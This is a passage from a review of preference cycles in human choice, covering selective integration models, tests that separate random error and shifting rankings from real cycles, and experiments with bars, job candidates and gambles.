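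1. The chooser reads one input for each option, possibly with some early noise.
2. She multiplies the lower input by w, a number between 0 and 1, and leaves the higher one alone.
3. She lets each total leak by a fraction λ and adds the new input to it.
4. Late noise shifts each total by a random amount.

In symbols, each option's total is

Y(t) = (1 − λ)Y(t − 1) + I(t) + late noise

where I(t) is the input after step 2. With w = 1 she uses all the information, and with w = 0 she ignores the lower input completely. (Some papers use w for the size of the discount, which is 1 − w here.)

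Take three options whose inputs arrive in this order:

| Moment | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 | 7 |
| 3 | 3 | 7 | 5 |
| Total | 15 | 15 | 15 |

With w = 0.5 and no leak or noise, the comparisons come out as follows:

| Comparison | Winner's total | Loser's total |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 7 + 5 + 1.5 = 13.5 | 2.5 + 1.5 + 7 = 11 |
| B over C | 5 + 1.5 + 7 = 13.5 | 1.5 + 7 + 2.5 = 11 |
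| C over A | 1.5 + 7 + 5 = 13.5 | 7 + 2.5 + 1.5 = 11 |

Each winner is ahead at two moments out of three, so it loses less to the discount.

A little algebra shows how close this is to a majority vote. At a moment when x is higher than y, x gains x − wy on its rival, which equals

(1 + w)/2 × (x − y) + (1 − w)/2 × (x + y)

The first term adds the plain differences, which cancel around any loop. The second is a bonus for being ahead that doesn't depend on how far ahead x is. In the comparison of A with B, A gets bonuses of 3 and 2 and B gets one of 2.5, which accounts for A's lead of 2.5. Unlike votes, the bonuses differ in size, because they are larger when both inputs are high.

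Swapping the options only reverses the sign of the result, so selective integration without noise is a skew-symmetric evaluator. Like the employer's threshold rule, it can also cycle when there are only two attributes. If A scores 11 and 1, B scores 10 and 5, and C scores 4 and 10, then with w = 0.5:

- A beats B by 11.5 to 10.
- B beats C by 12.5 to 12.
- C beats A by 12 to 11.5.

### Four experiments with bars

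Tsetsos, Moran and colleagues (2016), in *Economic irrationality is optimal during noisy decision making*, tested the model on 93 people in four experiments. In the first, 28 people watched two streams of nine bars side by side, with a new pair every 400 milliseconds. They then had to choose the stream whose bars were taller on average, and could earn a £15 bonus for accuracy. The instructions described the bars as two job candidates' scores on equally important dimensions, but did not name the dimensions.

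Most trials had a right answer, and individual participants got between 62% and 92% of these right. These trials were mixed with others in which both streams had the same average height. For the equal-average trials, the experimenters arranged one set of heights into three streams, so that A was taller than B in six of the nine pairs, B taller than C in six, and C taller than A in six. Participants chose the stream that was taller in six pairs 61%, 63% and 62% of the time in the three comparisons. When analysed individually, 17 of the 28 participants showed a statistically significant preference for the stream that was taller in more pairs.

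The discount needed to produce these figures may be small. The bars averaged roughly 105 pixels in height, and the fitted late noise was about 14 pixels per step. If we ignore leak, a 6% discount on the lower bar of each pair would be enough to produce a choice rate of 62%.

When the experimenters made every bar in one stream six pixels taller, people tended to choose that stream even if it won less often. The change left the number of wins the same, so participants were not simply counting wins. They were more accurate when the taller stream was also the more frequent winner.

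Haste doesn't explain the effect. It was about as strong when 17 people saw one pair per second. In a third experiment, with 27 people, the effect was stronger for streams of twelve pairs than for streams of six.

None of this shows that any one person has a stable cycle, because participants in the first experiment saw each comparison only once. In the fourth experiment, 21 people compared job candidates on intelligence, motivation and experience, with one pair of bars for each attribute. Each person had one set of three candidates and saw each comparison 162 times, except for two who completed half the trials. The order of the attributes varied at random.

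Eleven of the 21 participants significantly violated weak stochastic transitivity, ten in the predicted direction and one in reverse. The chance that all eleven were false alarms is about one in a billion. But only three of these violated the triangle inequality, which any mixture of rankings must satisfy. The participant with the clearest violation chose A over B 80% of the time, B over C 81%, and C over A 82%. These rates add up to 2.43, above the limit of 2. Seven of the other eight had choice rates consistent with picking one attribute at random on each trial and following it, with occasional mistakes. The eighth, whose cycle ran in reverse, can't have chosen that way, because every attribute favours two of the three choices in the predicted cycle. A mixture of other rankings would still fit that person's choices.

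Tsetsos and colleagues reply that the triangle inequality is too strict a test, because noise pulls every rate towards 50% and can hide a real cycle. That is true, but it only explains why the eight might have cycled without failing the test, and doesn't rule out alternation.

They also compared models, using a measure that penalises extra parameters. In every experiment, selective integration with late noise and no early noise was the best-fitting model for more people than any other. In the first experiment they included three versions of a rule that counts wins, and none was the best model for anyone.

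People favoured variable streams, as selective integration predicts. Suppose one option scores 20 and then 10, while the other scores 15 both times. Each wins once, so counting wins gives a tie, and Landry and Webb's rule of dividing by the sum slightly favours the steady option. Selective integration with w = 0.5 halves the lower score at each moment, so the variable option comes out ahead, by 25 (20 + 5) to 22.5 (7.5 + 15). In the first experiment, accuracy was 23 percentage points higher when the taller stream was the more variable one than when it was the steadier one.

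### Why throwing information away can help

If the only noise is in the inputs, discounting can only reduce accuracy. The argument for discounting depends on late noise, which enters after the chooser has read the inputs. This noise has a fixed size, so it does less harm when the totals are far apart.

Take the samples averaging 100 and 95 again. After twelve of them, the better option's total is ahead by 60 on average. With w = 0.5 the average lead grows to 207, because the better option usually wins more often and so loses less to the discount. Late noise with a standard deviation of 15 per step, one of the levels in the paper's simulations, then has these effects on accuracy:

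| | No late noise | Late noise of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| All information used (w = 1) | 89% | 75% |
| Lower input halved (w = 0.5) | 86% | 84% |

The discount reduces performance by three points when there is no late noise and improves it by nine points when there is. The reduction occurs because the worse option sometimes wins more often.

As early noise increases, the winner at each moment is less likely to be the better option, so the best discount shrinks towards zero. Tsetsos and colleagues acknowledge that amplifying both inputs equally could work better, and in this example tripling both would give 86%. They argue that brains can't amplify signals without limit because neural activity uses energy, whereas discounting reduces that activity. "Optimal" in their title therefore means the best setting of w under these constraints, and other procedures might do better.

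The benefit also depends on where the scale starts. If the samples averaged 5 and 0 instead of 100 and 95, with the same spread, halving the lower input would reduce accuracy from 75% to 72%. The discount would hardly widen the gap between the options, because the weaker option's samples would already average 0.

If people discount to cope with late noise, those with more late noise should discount more. Tsetsos and colleagues found this in all four experiments, with correlations between 0.52 and 0.81. The fitting method did not create the correlation, since simulated people whose noise and discount were unrelated showed almost none (0.03). But the correlation doesn't establish that the discount is an adaptation to noise, because someone who pays little attention to the task might have noisy totals and also neglect the weaker option.

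*Why Contextual Preference Reversals Maximize Expected Value* makes a related argument about people who change their preference between two options when a third appears. It derives these reversals from the assumption that people make the best use of noisy observations.

### Attention that only switches

Switching attention between attributes can produce a cycle without the discount, but the cycle is usually weak. Suppose the differences between A and B on the three attributes are 2, 2 and −4. Someone comparing A with B looks at one attribute at random, adds its difference to a running total, and repeats this a fixed number of times. If the total is zero, she tosses a coin.

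| Number of looks | Chooses A over B |
|---|---|
| 1 | 67% |
| 2 | 44% |
| 3 | 52% |
| 4 | 59% |
| 5 | 46% |
| 6 | 52% |

The other two pairs in the cycle give the same figures. With one look, the process amounts to alternating between criteria. With two looks, the cycle reverses, because one look at the large difference outweighs one look at a small difference. With many looks, the rate settles near 50%, because the average difference is zero.

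If she stops as soon as one option is far enough ahead, the direction is more stable. She chooses A 67% of the time if a lead of 2 is enough, and 52% or 53% of the time if she needs a lead of 4 or 6.

Leak can have a similar effect when the order of the attributes varies. If each total loses a fifth at every step, A finishes 1.12 behind B when the large difference comes last, 0.08 ahead when it comes in the middle, and 1.04 ahead when it comes first. Without noise, A wins in two thirds of the orders. But its average lead is zero, so moderate noise brings its win rate back to 50%. For any fixed order, leak only changes the weights in a weighted sum, so the ranking is transitive.

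This matters for the fourth experiment, where the order did vary. Davis-Stober and colleagues objected that the violations came from pooling different types of trial, and that a model in which each option's value doesn't depend on the other option might explain the data. The original team rejected both points in *Reply to Davis-Stober et al* (Tsetsos, Moran and colleagues, 2016).

Their first paper had tested one version of this explanation. They simulated the experiment using each participant's fitted leak and noise but no discount, and got choice rates close to 50%. Even for the two participants whose simulated rates were furthest from 50%, significant violations appeared in only 3.2% and 0.15% of simulated sessions. Leak is therefore unlikely to have caused the violations. The simulations do not rule out that people changed their ranking from trial to trial for some other reason.

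### Later tests

Cao, Tsetsos and Zhang (2022), in *Clarifying the role of an unavailable distractor in human multiattribute choice*, reanalysed data from 144 people who chose between prizes that differed in size and probability. On some trials a third option appeared that they couldn't choose, and it changed their preferences between the other two. Selective integration explained these changes better than the rival models, and people with noisier choices again discounted more. When only two options appeared, however, a weighted sum of size and probability already described the choices well. These results support the model as an account of third options, but the study didn't test for cycles.

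In *Sources of imprecision in integrated value comparisons*, Mezzadri and Woodford (2026) tested more directly whether the pairing of inputs matters. Their 112 participants saw two sequences of seven numbers, one pair at a time, and judged which sequence had the larger sum. The experimenters changed only how the numbers were paired. When similar numbers appeared together, people were right 74% of the time. When the pairing put one sequence slightly ahead in most pairs and far behind in the rest, accuracy fell to 52% or 53%. No process that values each sequence separately would produce this drop.

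Yet selective integration was not the best model for any participant. A model that raises each difference to a power fitted 55–60% of people best. This is a case of Tversky's additive-difference model, and powers below 1 give the same cycles as majority counting. For some people the fitted power was near zero, which amounts to counting wins. For another 30–40%, the best model made comparisons noisier when the paired numbers were further apart. That noise lowers accuracy without favouring either sequence, so it wouldn't produce a cycle.

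I would give the failure of selective integration less weight than the effect of pairing, because Mezzadri and Woodford rescaled the numbers to run from −1 to 1 before fitting the models. Multiplying a negative number by a w below 1 raises it. If the inputs are −0.6 and −0.8 and w is 0.5, the lower input becomes −0.4 and overtakes the higher. The fitted model therefore often helped the weaker option instead of discounting it. The two sequences were also about equally variable, so the task could not reveal the preference for variable sequences that supported selective integration in the earlier experiments.

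The 2012 model also ignores attention drawn by eye-catching stimuli, as *The influence of attention on value integration* points out. More generally, Tsetsos and Cao argue in *Perspectives on the mechanistic underpinnings of choice biases* that several mechanisms can produce the same biases and that choices alone can't show which one is responsible. They propose using brain recordings to track attention while people decide.

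### One quantity and many moments

In the first experiment with bars, people judged a single quantity, average height. The nine pairs of bars acted like nine voters, but the experimenter had put them there. The smallest number of orders needed to explain the resulting cycle is three, but that number reflects only how the experimenter had shuffled the bars. If every stream had shown the same bars from tallest to shortest, the three streams would have been identical, with no differences to produce a cycle.

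Something similar may happen in much simpler animals. *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects* traces intransitive choices in a worm to single sensory neurons, where one option changes the neuron's response to another.

Naming the attributes doesn't show whether a person has several internal criteria either, because two explanations predict the same cycle. When she sees scores for intelligence, motivation and experience, she might treat them as three criteria and choose the option that wins on most of them. Or she might have one standard, the highest average score, but give some scores less weight when she applies it.

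Voting and selective integration predict different responses to some changes. Adding 10 to every score doesn't change how any criterion ranks the options, so a vote would give the same result. Under selective integration with w = 0.5, A's lead over B would grow from 2.5 to 7.5, and the cycle should become more reliable.

Asking people which option to reject should also help distinguish the two explanations. Usher, Tsetsos and colleagues propose in *Selective Integration* that attention favours information that fits the goal. When the goal is to reject something, the chooser would discount the higher input at each moment. A would then total 9 and B 11.5, so she would reject A, the same option she picks when asked which she wants. Someone who decides by a vote among her criteria would reject B.

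## How random error and shifting rankings imitate cycles

A person whose ranking has no cycle can still choose in a cycle if she sometimes gives the wrong answer or if her ranking changes between questions.

### One cycle from three answers

Suppose a person ranks the options ABC and answers each question wrongly with probability e. She gives the cycle A over B, B over C, C over A if she gets the first two right and the third wrong, which has probability (1 − e)²e. The reverse cycle takes two errors and one right answer, so its probability is e²(1 − e). The total probability of a cycle is therefore e(1 − e).

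| Error rate | A over B, B over C, C over A | Reverse cycle | Either cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8.1% | 0.9% | 9% |
| 20% | 12.8% | 3.2% | 16% |
| 30% | 14.7% | 6.3% | 21% |
| 50% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 25% |

When errors are rare, cycles are almost as common as errors on a single question. They also run mostly in one direction. If everyone in a group has the ranking ABC and errs on 10% of questions, one cycle will be nine times as common as its reverse, even though nobody has a cyclic preference.

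Equal error rates can't easily explain May's results, however. If his students erred equally often on every pair, at most 4/27 of them (14.8%) would show any particular cycle, whatever rankings they held, but 27% showed the cycle he predicted. The limit rises to nearly half if one pair is much harder than the other two. For example, about half of a class would show the cycle if every student ranked the partners ABC, never erred on A versus B or B versus C, and guessed between A and C.

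More options create more chances for a cycle. Five options contain ten sets of three, so someone with a 10% error rate will produce 0.9 cycles of three on average each time she goes through all the pairs. The number of cycles is also a poor measure of how far someone is from a ranking. *Transitivity of preferences*, by the psychologist Michel Regenwetter and his co-authors, gives the example of someone who prefers the larger of any two whole numbers from 0 to 101, except in one pair. She has one cycle of three if she prefers 0 to 2, but 100 if she instead prefers 0 to 101.

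### One ranking with noise

Researchers therefore ask each question many times and study how often the person chooses each option. Here, p(A,B) is the probability that she takes A over B. The patterns these probabilities can form depend on the kind of error she makes.

The strictest assumption is the independent-noise model, in which each option has a fixed score and random error of the same kind affects every score. A person is then more likely to choose the higher-scoring of two options the further apart their scores are. If A is ahead of B and B is ahead of C, A's lead over C is the sum of those two leads. She must therefore choose A over C at least as often as she chooses either A over B or B over C, a property called strong stochastic transitivity.

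People can violate strong stochastic transitivity without having cyclic preferences. In *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals*, Birnbaum (2021) describes someone who, offered a trip to Paris or a trip to Rome, picks each half the time. She always takes Rome plus a dollar over Rome alone. Strong stochastic transitivity implies that she should also always take Rome plus a dollar over Paris, but the extra dollar hardly affects that choice, and she still picks Paris about half the time.

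A weaker assumption is that the error on each pair is symmetric, so that it is as likely to favour one option as the other by any given amount. Some pairs can now be noisier than others, but she will still choose the better option in each pair at least half the time. Her majority choices will therefore follow her ranking, a property called weak stochastic transitivity. This also holds if her errors aren't symmetric, as long as she errs less than half the time on every pair.

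A person whose errors average zero may still usually choose the option she values less. Suppose she values A 2 points more than C, but underrates A's lead by 3 points two thirds of the time and overrates it by 6 points the rest of the time. Her errors average zero, yet she chooses C two thirds of the time. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues show that errors like these around a single ranking can reproduce the choice rates of someone who alternates between three rankings.

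Nobody can observe the errors directly, so one proposed method uses response times. People usually decide faster when the difference between two options seems larger. In the example, C seems ahead by only 1 point when she takes C, and A seems ahead by 8 points when she takes A, so her choices of A should be faster. Under this method, she counts as preferring C only if she chose C more often than A among the answers she gave within one second, within two seconds, and so on for every time limit. Here A would lead among her fastest answers, so C's overall majority would not count as a preference.

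If the preferences identified in this way form a cycle, errors that average zero around fixed scores can't explain it. But this conclusion depends on the link between response speed and the size of the difference between options. Someone might pick a criterion at random for each question and answer equally fast however far apart the options are on it. If her criteria rank the options ABC, BCA and CAB, the method would wrongly identify a cyclic preference.

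### Rankings that change

Regenwetter and his co-authors describe a student who lets his adviser choose between two meeting places three times a week. She picks the alumni centre (A) over the library (B), the library over the coffee shop (C), and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each two thirds of the time. This happens because she teaches in a different building each day and always chooses the nearer place. From nearest to farthest, the order is ABC on Mondays, BCA on Wednesdays, and CAB on Fridays.

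Her choices violate weak stochastic transitivity, even though she follows a ranking each day and has only one aim, a short walk. Evidence that someone uses several rankings is therefore not by itself evidence that she has several criteria.

A second adviser takes A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time, and A over C 70% of the time. His majority choices follow the ranking ABC, but he can't always be choosing the nearer place. If he were, he would be closer to B than to A on at most 10% of days, and closer to C than to B on at most 10%. On the remaining days, at least 80%, A would be nearest and C furthest, so he would take A over C at least 80% of the time, not 70%.

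The general rule is the triangle inequality:

1 ≤ p(A,B) + p(B,C) + p(C,A) ≤ 2

The upper limit distinguishes alternation from a joint vote, and the lower limit is the same rule applied to the reverse cycle. The second adviser's total is 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.3, or 2.1.

Birnbaum points out that someone who always ranks the options ABC will choose A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% and C over A 30% if she errs 10% of the time on the first two pairs and 30% on the third. *Transitivity of preferences* treats the rationality of a person with these choice rates as in doubt. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues use error rates of 5%, 5% and 25%, which make the three choice probabilities add up to 2.15. Without errors, the total can't exceed 2 for someone whose rankings are always transitive, even if they shift.

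If the error rates on the three pairs are e₁, e₂ and e₃, the total is 2 − e₁ − e₂ + e₃. It exceeds 2 only when e₃, the error rate for A and C, is higher than e₁ and e₂ combined. That would be odd if pairs were hard to compare only when their values were close, since A and C are furthest apart in value. It is more plausible if A and C are hard to compare for another reason, as Rome and Paris are.

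The following table compares five choosers.

| Chooser | p(A,B) | p(B,C) | p(C,A) | Total | Strong | Weak | Triangle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally spaced scores with independent noise | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.12 | 1.58 | met | met | met |
| Rome plus a dollar (A), Rome (B), Paris (C) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | violated | met | met |
| Ranking ABC with errors of 5%, 5% and 25% | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.25 | 2.15 | violated | met | violated |
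| Alternation among ABC, BCA and CAB | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 2 | violated | violated | met |
| Joint vote of ABC, BCA and CAB | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | violated | violated | violated |

The third and fourth choosers show that neither the weak condition nor the triangle inequality implies the other. Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025) make the same point in *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, where they test both conditions on language models.

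Violating both conditions on the same three options is much stronger evidence than violating either one. In that case she makes each choice in the cycle at least half the time, and the three rates add up to more than 2. Suppose she follows a mixture of rankings but sometimes errs, and is equally likely to err whichever option she truly prefers. Such errors pull every rate towards one half, so without them the three rates would have been at least as high and would still add up to more than 2, which no mixture of rankings allows.

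Three participants in the job-candidate experiment by Tsetsos and colleagues violated both. The clearest case had a total of 2.43, but even this could result from errors that favour one option in each pair, which can raise the total to as much as 2.5.

### Cycles that pass the tests

These conditions can also miss real cycles. In *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, Birnbaum (2011) imagines someone who answers the three questions in each of 100 rounds. In 66 rounds she prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and in the other 34 she gives the reverse answers. Every round contains a cycle, but her rates for A over B, B over C, and C over A are 66% each. They add up to 1.98, so they satisfy the triangle inequality. Her rates are almost the same as those of the first adviser, who never has a cyclic preference.

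A person who chooses by Tversky's additive-difference model could switch between opposite preference cycles if the function she applies to differences changes over time, for example from the square root to the square.

A person can even satisfy both conditions while cycling in most rounds. If she has one cycle in a third of rounds, the reverse cycle in another third and the ranking ABC in the rest, her rates of choosing A over B, B over C and C over A are 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3. Her majority choices follow the ranking ABC, and the rates add up to 5/3.

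### Separating error from change

True-and-error models, which go back to 1971 work by Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic, use repetition to measure error. The experimenter asks each question twice in a session, with other questions in between, and holds many sessions. The models assume that a person's true preferences stay the same within a session but may change between sessions. They also assume that each pair of options has its own error rate, below 50%.

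If she gives two different answers to the same question in one session, exactly one of them is an error. If her error rate on that question is e, she will contradict herself with probability 2e(1 − e), whichever option she truly prefers. If she contradicts herself 18% of the time, her error rate is therefore 10%.

Birnbaum (2013), in *True-and-error models violate independence and yet they are testable*, gives invented results that include these two cases, each covering 100 sessions:

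| Answers in one session | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| A both times | 30 | 16 |
| A, then B | 10 | 24 |
| B, then A | 10 | 24 |
| B both times | 50 | 36 |

Both people choose B 60% of the time. The first contradicts herself in 20 of 100 sessions, which implies an error rate of 11% and a true preference for B in 63% of sessions. The second contradicts herself in 48, which implies that she always prefers B but errs 40% of the time. Regenwetter and his co-authors find theories with error rates approaching 50% unsatisfying. The model is also testable, because it predicts that A followed by B is as common as B followed by A. Counts of 25 and 5 would be strong evidence against it.

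With three pairs, the experimenter estimates three error rates and how often the person truly holds each of the eight possible patterns of preference, two of which are cycles. Six answers per session give 64 possible combinations, more than enough to test the model. If the model fits, the experimenter sets the probability of both cycles to zero and checks whether the fit becomes much worse.

The person with the ranking ABC and error rates of 5%, 5% and 25% gives a particular cycle in 23% of rounds, but gives it twice in only 5% of sessions. She gives the ranking ABC twice in 46% of sessions. Someone with a stable cyclic preference and a 10% error rate on every pair would repeat the cycle in 53% of sessions.

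Birnbaum also invented four sets of results in which the person makes each choice in a cycle 60% of the time. All four violate weak stochastic transitivity and satisfy the triangle inequality, with a total of 1.8. The answers within each session show how different they are:

| Results | Sessions with a cycle in the first round | Sessions with the same cycle in both rounds | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
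| 1 | 9 of 100 | 1 | changing rankings, with errors |
| 2 | 73 of 100 | 53 | changing cycles, with errors |
| 3 | 41 of 100 | 27 | some cycles and some rankings, with errors |
| 4 | 28 of 100 | 5 | a new ranking for every question, or one cycle with 40% errors |

### The dispute over independence

The fourth set is ambiguous because the person's first answer to a question doesn't help predict her second. She might draw a new ranking for every question, or she might have one constant cyclic preference and make many errors. Birnbaum acknowledges that a true-and-error model with only one true pattern makes the same predictions as independent choices.

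True-and-error models can mistake shifting rankings for a cycle. If someone switches evenly among ABC, BCA and CAB, drawing a new ranking for every question, the model will fit a single cyclic preference with an error rate of one third. Tests based on the triangle inequality can miss real cycles when those cycles change between sessions. Which method is more reliable depends partly on how quickly people's rankings change.

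Regenwetter and his co-authors asked 18 people to choose between gambles, showing each pair 20 times. Their statistical test treated a person's 20 answers to each pair as independent, with the same probability of choosing a given gamble each time. They put other questions between the repetitions so that people would not remember their earlier answers.

Birnbaum doubted that this was enough. In other data, from 327 people who answered ten questions twice, he found that the two answers agreed far more often than independence would predict. On one question, 181 people chose the safer gamble both times, compared with an expected 143. But this is weak evidence about any one person, because people with different tastes would produce the same pattern even if each person's own answers were independent. His reanalysis of the data from the 18 people is more relevant. For 15 of them, answers in two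 rounds agreed less the further apart the rounds were.

In *Reply*, Cha, Choi and colleagues (2013) defended the original analysis by counting how often each person's choice switched from one presentation of a pair to the next. Only about 3% of their 540 tests found a significant departure from independence, no more than chance would produce. But this test is poor at detecting gradual change. Suppose someone chooses A 60% of the time in the first ten presentations and 80% in the last ten. She will switch 7.6 times on average, compared with 8.0 for someone who chooses A 70% of the time throughout. The standard error is about 2.2, so the test would almost never detect the difference.

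Cha and colleagues also objected that Birnbaum's later tests of independence had unknown false-alarm rates. In their own simulations, tests meant to have a 5% false-alarm rate had rates between 4.2% and 6.4%, too small a discrepancy to matter much. A better objection was that no participant had significant results in all three sets of gambles. Even so, the test for gradual change was significant for five of the 18 people in each set, when chance would produce about one.

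Birnbaum's 2021 experiment measured both kinds of inconsistency. Twenty-two people completed 30 short sessions within two hours and answered each question twice per session. They contradicted themselves 13.5% of the time within sessions and 18.1% of the time between sessions. Error alone would therefore account for about three quarters of the contradictions between sessions, but preferences also drifted. The higher rate between sessions is good evidence that people don't draw a new ranking for every question, at least when choosing between gambles.

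The triangle inequality remains valid when a person's rankings drift. As Cha and colleagues point out, only the statistical test requires independence. If the inequality holds at every moment, it also holds for the average, however the rankings change. A clear violation is therefore still evidence against an error-free mixture of rankings. Satisfying the inequality is much less informative. One of Birnbaum's participants satisfied it on all four sets of gambles, despite giving the same cycle every time in the last eight sessions.

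The table lists what each result can rule out, assuming it isn't due to chance in sampling. "Unbiased" errors are equally likely whichever option the person truly prefers, and occur less than half the time. A "real cycle" could come from a joint vote, a single evaluator, attribute counting or selective attention, and these tests can't distinguish between them.

| Result | Excludes | Still possible |
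|---|---|---|
| One cycle in one round | one fixed ranking without errors | everything else |
| Violation of strong stochastic transitivity | fixed scores with independent, identical noise | one ranking with unequal errors; changing rankings; a real cycle |
| Violation of weak stochastic transitivity | one ranking with error rates below half | changing rankings; a real cycle |
| Violation of the triangle inequality | changing rankings without errors | one ranking with many errors on one pair; a real cycle |
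| Violation of both the weak condition and the triangle inequality | changing rankings, with or without unbiased errors | biased errors; a real cycle |
| True-and-error model fits much worse without cycles | rankings that last a whole session, with unbiased errors | a new ranking for every question; a real cycle |
| Response times identify a cycle | fixed scores with errors that average zero | alternation at a speed unrelated to the size of the difference; a real cycle |

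## What experiments on people have found

Since the 1950s, critics have responded to nearly every report of preference cycles in people by arguing that error or shifting rankings could explain the cycles. Researchers have pursued this dispute furthest with gambles, because they can set the prizes and chances exactly and repeat the questions many times.

### Tversky's gambles

In 1969, Tversky set out to find people who follow the threshold rule, which ignores small differences on one attribute. He used five gambles:

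| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| B | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| C | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| D | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| E | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Each card gave the prize as a number but showed the chance of winning only as the black part of a disc. The black part differed by just 15 degrees between neighbouring gambles. Tversky expected some people to choose the gamble with the larger prize when the chances looked similar, and the one with the better chance when the chances clearly differed.

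He first tested 18 Harvard students and kept the eight who took the larger prize in at least three of the four neighbouring pairs but took E over A. A student choosing by coin toss would pass 16% of the time, so we would expect about three of the 18 to pass by luck. Because he preselected the students, the experiment can't measure how common cycles are, but it can still show whether a particular student cycles.

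The eight students then chose between each pair 20 times over five weekly sessions. Six violated weak stochastic transitivity, all in the predicted direction, and Tversky found the violation significant for five. The first student chose A over B 75% of the time, B over C 85%, C over D 80% and D over E 85%, but A over E only 15%. Another student described the threshold rule almost exactly. When asked whether it could lead to intransitive choices, the student answered, "I do not think so, but I am not sure."

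The predicted pattern was less common when Tversky changed the spacing of the gambles. Of 36 other students, 13 showed it with the original gambles, but only six did when he doubled the gaps between the chances, and eight when he shrank the gaps between the prizes. This fits the threshold rule, since larger gaps in chance are harder to ignore and smaller gaps in prize are less tempting.

In a second experiment, students chose between college applicants, using profiles that Tversky had adjusted to each student's apparent threshold. Cycles appeared in 31% of the sets of three, compared with the 20% he expected from fixed rankings with errors. I give this result less weight because the instructions told students that intellectual ability would naturally matter most and that the scores might not be perfectly reliable, which comes close to suggesting the rule.

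### Reanalysis and replication

Iverson and Falmagne reanalysed the gamble data in 1985 and found a significant violation for only one of the eight students, according to Alós-Ferrer and colleagues. One weakness of Tversky's test is that the standard it applied to each student depended on that student's own data, specifically on how many of the student's choice rates fell on the wrong side of one half.

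Even a genuine violation of weak stochastic transitivity could come from changing rankings. The usual check for this is the triangle inequality. *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences* notes that with up to five options, it is a complete test of whether some mixture of rankings fits. Tversky's first student took A over C 70% of the time, C over E 60% and E over A 85%. These proportions add up to 2.15, above the triangle inequality's limit of 2, but with 20 answers per pair the standard error of the sum is about 0.17, so the student might have had a cyclic preference or switched between rankings.

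Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober tested 18 people in a replication of Tversky's experiment, and checked directly whether the choices satisfied the triangle inequality. They concluded that almost everyone's choices were consistent with transitive preferences. Their test would easily have detected a person with one stable cycle and few errors, but it could have missed people who cycled only some of the time. The replication therefore mainly shows that stable cycles are rare with these gambles.

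Other researchers have used the same design and reached different conclusions. Birnbaum describes a 2019 study by Davis-Stober and others, who tested people both sober and after drinking alcohol. A threshold rule best fit the choices of about half of them, and a ranking best fit the choices of the other half. In a 2020 review of seven studies with 129 participants, Ranyard and others found that about 30% of participants seemed to violate weak stochastic transitivity in the way a simplified version of Tversky's additive-difference model predicts.

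Birnbaum doubts that people use either rule, because both ignore any attribute on which the options are equal. Suppose one gamble pays $95 if you win and $5 if you lose, while another pays $55 or $20. If both have the same chance of winning, someone using either rule must make the same choice whether that chance is 95% or 10%. In two of his studies, with 1,405 and 136 participants, many people's choices depended on that chance, including those of the very few who cycled systematically.

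### Lotteries designed to produce cycles

Hugo Steinhaus and Stanisław Trybula pointed out in 1959 that "likely to be larger than" need not be transitive. One of their applications was testing the strength of steel bars. Bars from batch A may usually be stronger than bars from batch B, while bars from B are usually stronger than bars from C, and bars from C are usually stronger than bars from A.

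Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, illustrate the paradox with a fund manager who rewards a broker for choosing the portfolio that earns the most. The portfolios' returns are independent:

- A earns $4m with probability 2/3 and $1m otherwise.
- B earns $3m for certain.
- C earns $5m with probability 1/3 and $2m otherwise.

A beats B with probability 2/3, and B beats C with probability 2/3. C beats A with probability 5/9, because C wins whenever it earns $5m (probability 1/3) and also when it earns $2m and A earns $1m (probability 2/9). A broker who is offered two portfolios at a time and wants only the reward should therefore choose in a cycle.

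Changing the probabilities can make all three wins equally likely. If A earns $4m and C earns $2m, each with probability q, then A beats B with probability q, B beats C with probability q, and C beats A with probability 1 − q². These are equal when q = (√5 − 1)/2, or about 61.8%. Steinhaus and Trybula proved that no three independent gambles can make all three probabilities higher than this.

Butler and Pogrebna used the paradox to design ten sets of three lotteries, and added an eleventh set of a more familiar kind as a control. One of the ten sets produced far more cycles than the others:

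| Lottery | Equally likely prizes | Average |
|---|---|---|
| X | £15, £15, £3 | £11.00 |
| Y | £10, £10, £10 | £10.00 |
| Z | £27, £5, £5 | £12.33 |

One hundred students at the University of Warwick chose between lotteries, answering every question twice, and played one of their choices for money. Lottery X probably pays more than Y, Y probably pays more than Z, and Z probably pays more than X. The screen listed three prizes for every lottery, including the one with a certain payoff, so event-splitting can't explain the results.

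Across the ten sets, 26.5% of the answer triples formed cycles, compared with 6% for the control. Answering at random would give 25%, so the average alone is weak evidence that the cycles reflect real preferences. Comparing students by how consistently they answered gives better evidence. The 51 students who changed their answers least averaged 6.2 cycles out of a possible 20, and the other 49 averaged 4.6. If error were the main cause, the more consistent students should have had fewer cycles.

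For the set in the table, the rate of cycles was 59.5%. If everyone followed rankings, fixed or changing, and erred less than half the time on each pair, the rate could be at most 50%. It would approach 50% only if people guessed on one pair and never erred on the other two. The excess over 50% is modest for a sample of 100 people, but a pilot study also found a high rate for this set, with 19 of 27 people cycling.

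Most of these cycles went in the opposite direction from the one that the theory behind the design predicted. Across all ten sets, about 7% of the answers formed the cycle that comes from choosing the probable winner, and 19% formed the reverse (Y over X, Z over Y, and X over Z). Butler and Pogrebna had expected some conflict because they had also designed the lotteries to resemble those in preference-reversal experiments, where cycles usually go in this reverse direction. Tversky's additive-difference model can produce either cycle. In Birnbaum's version, which uses one curve for the value of money, raising each difference to the power 0.7 gives the first cycle for the set in the table, and raising it to 1.3 gives the reverse.

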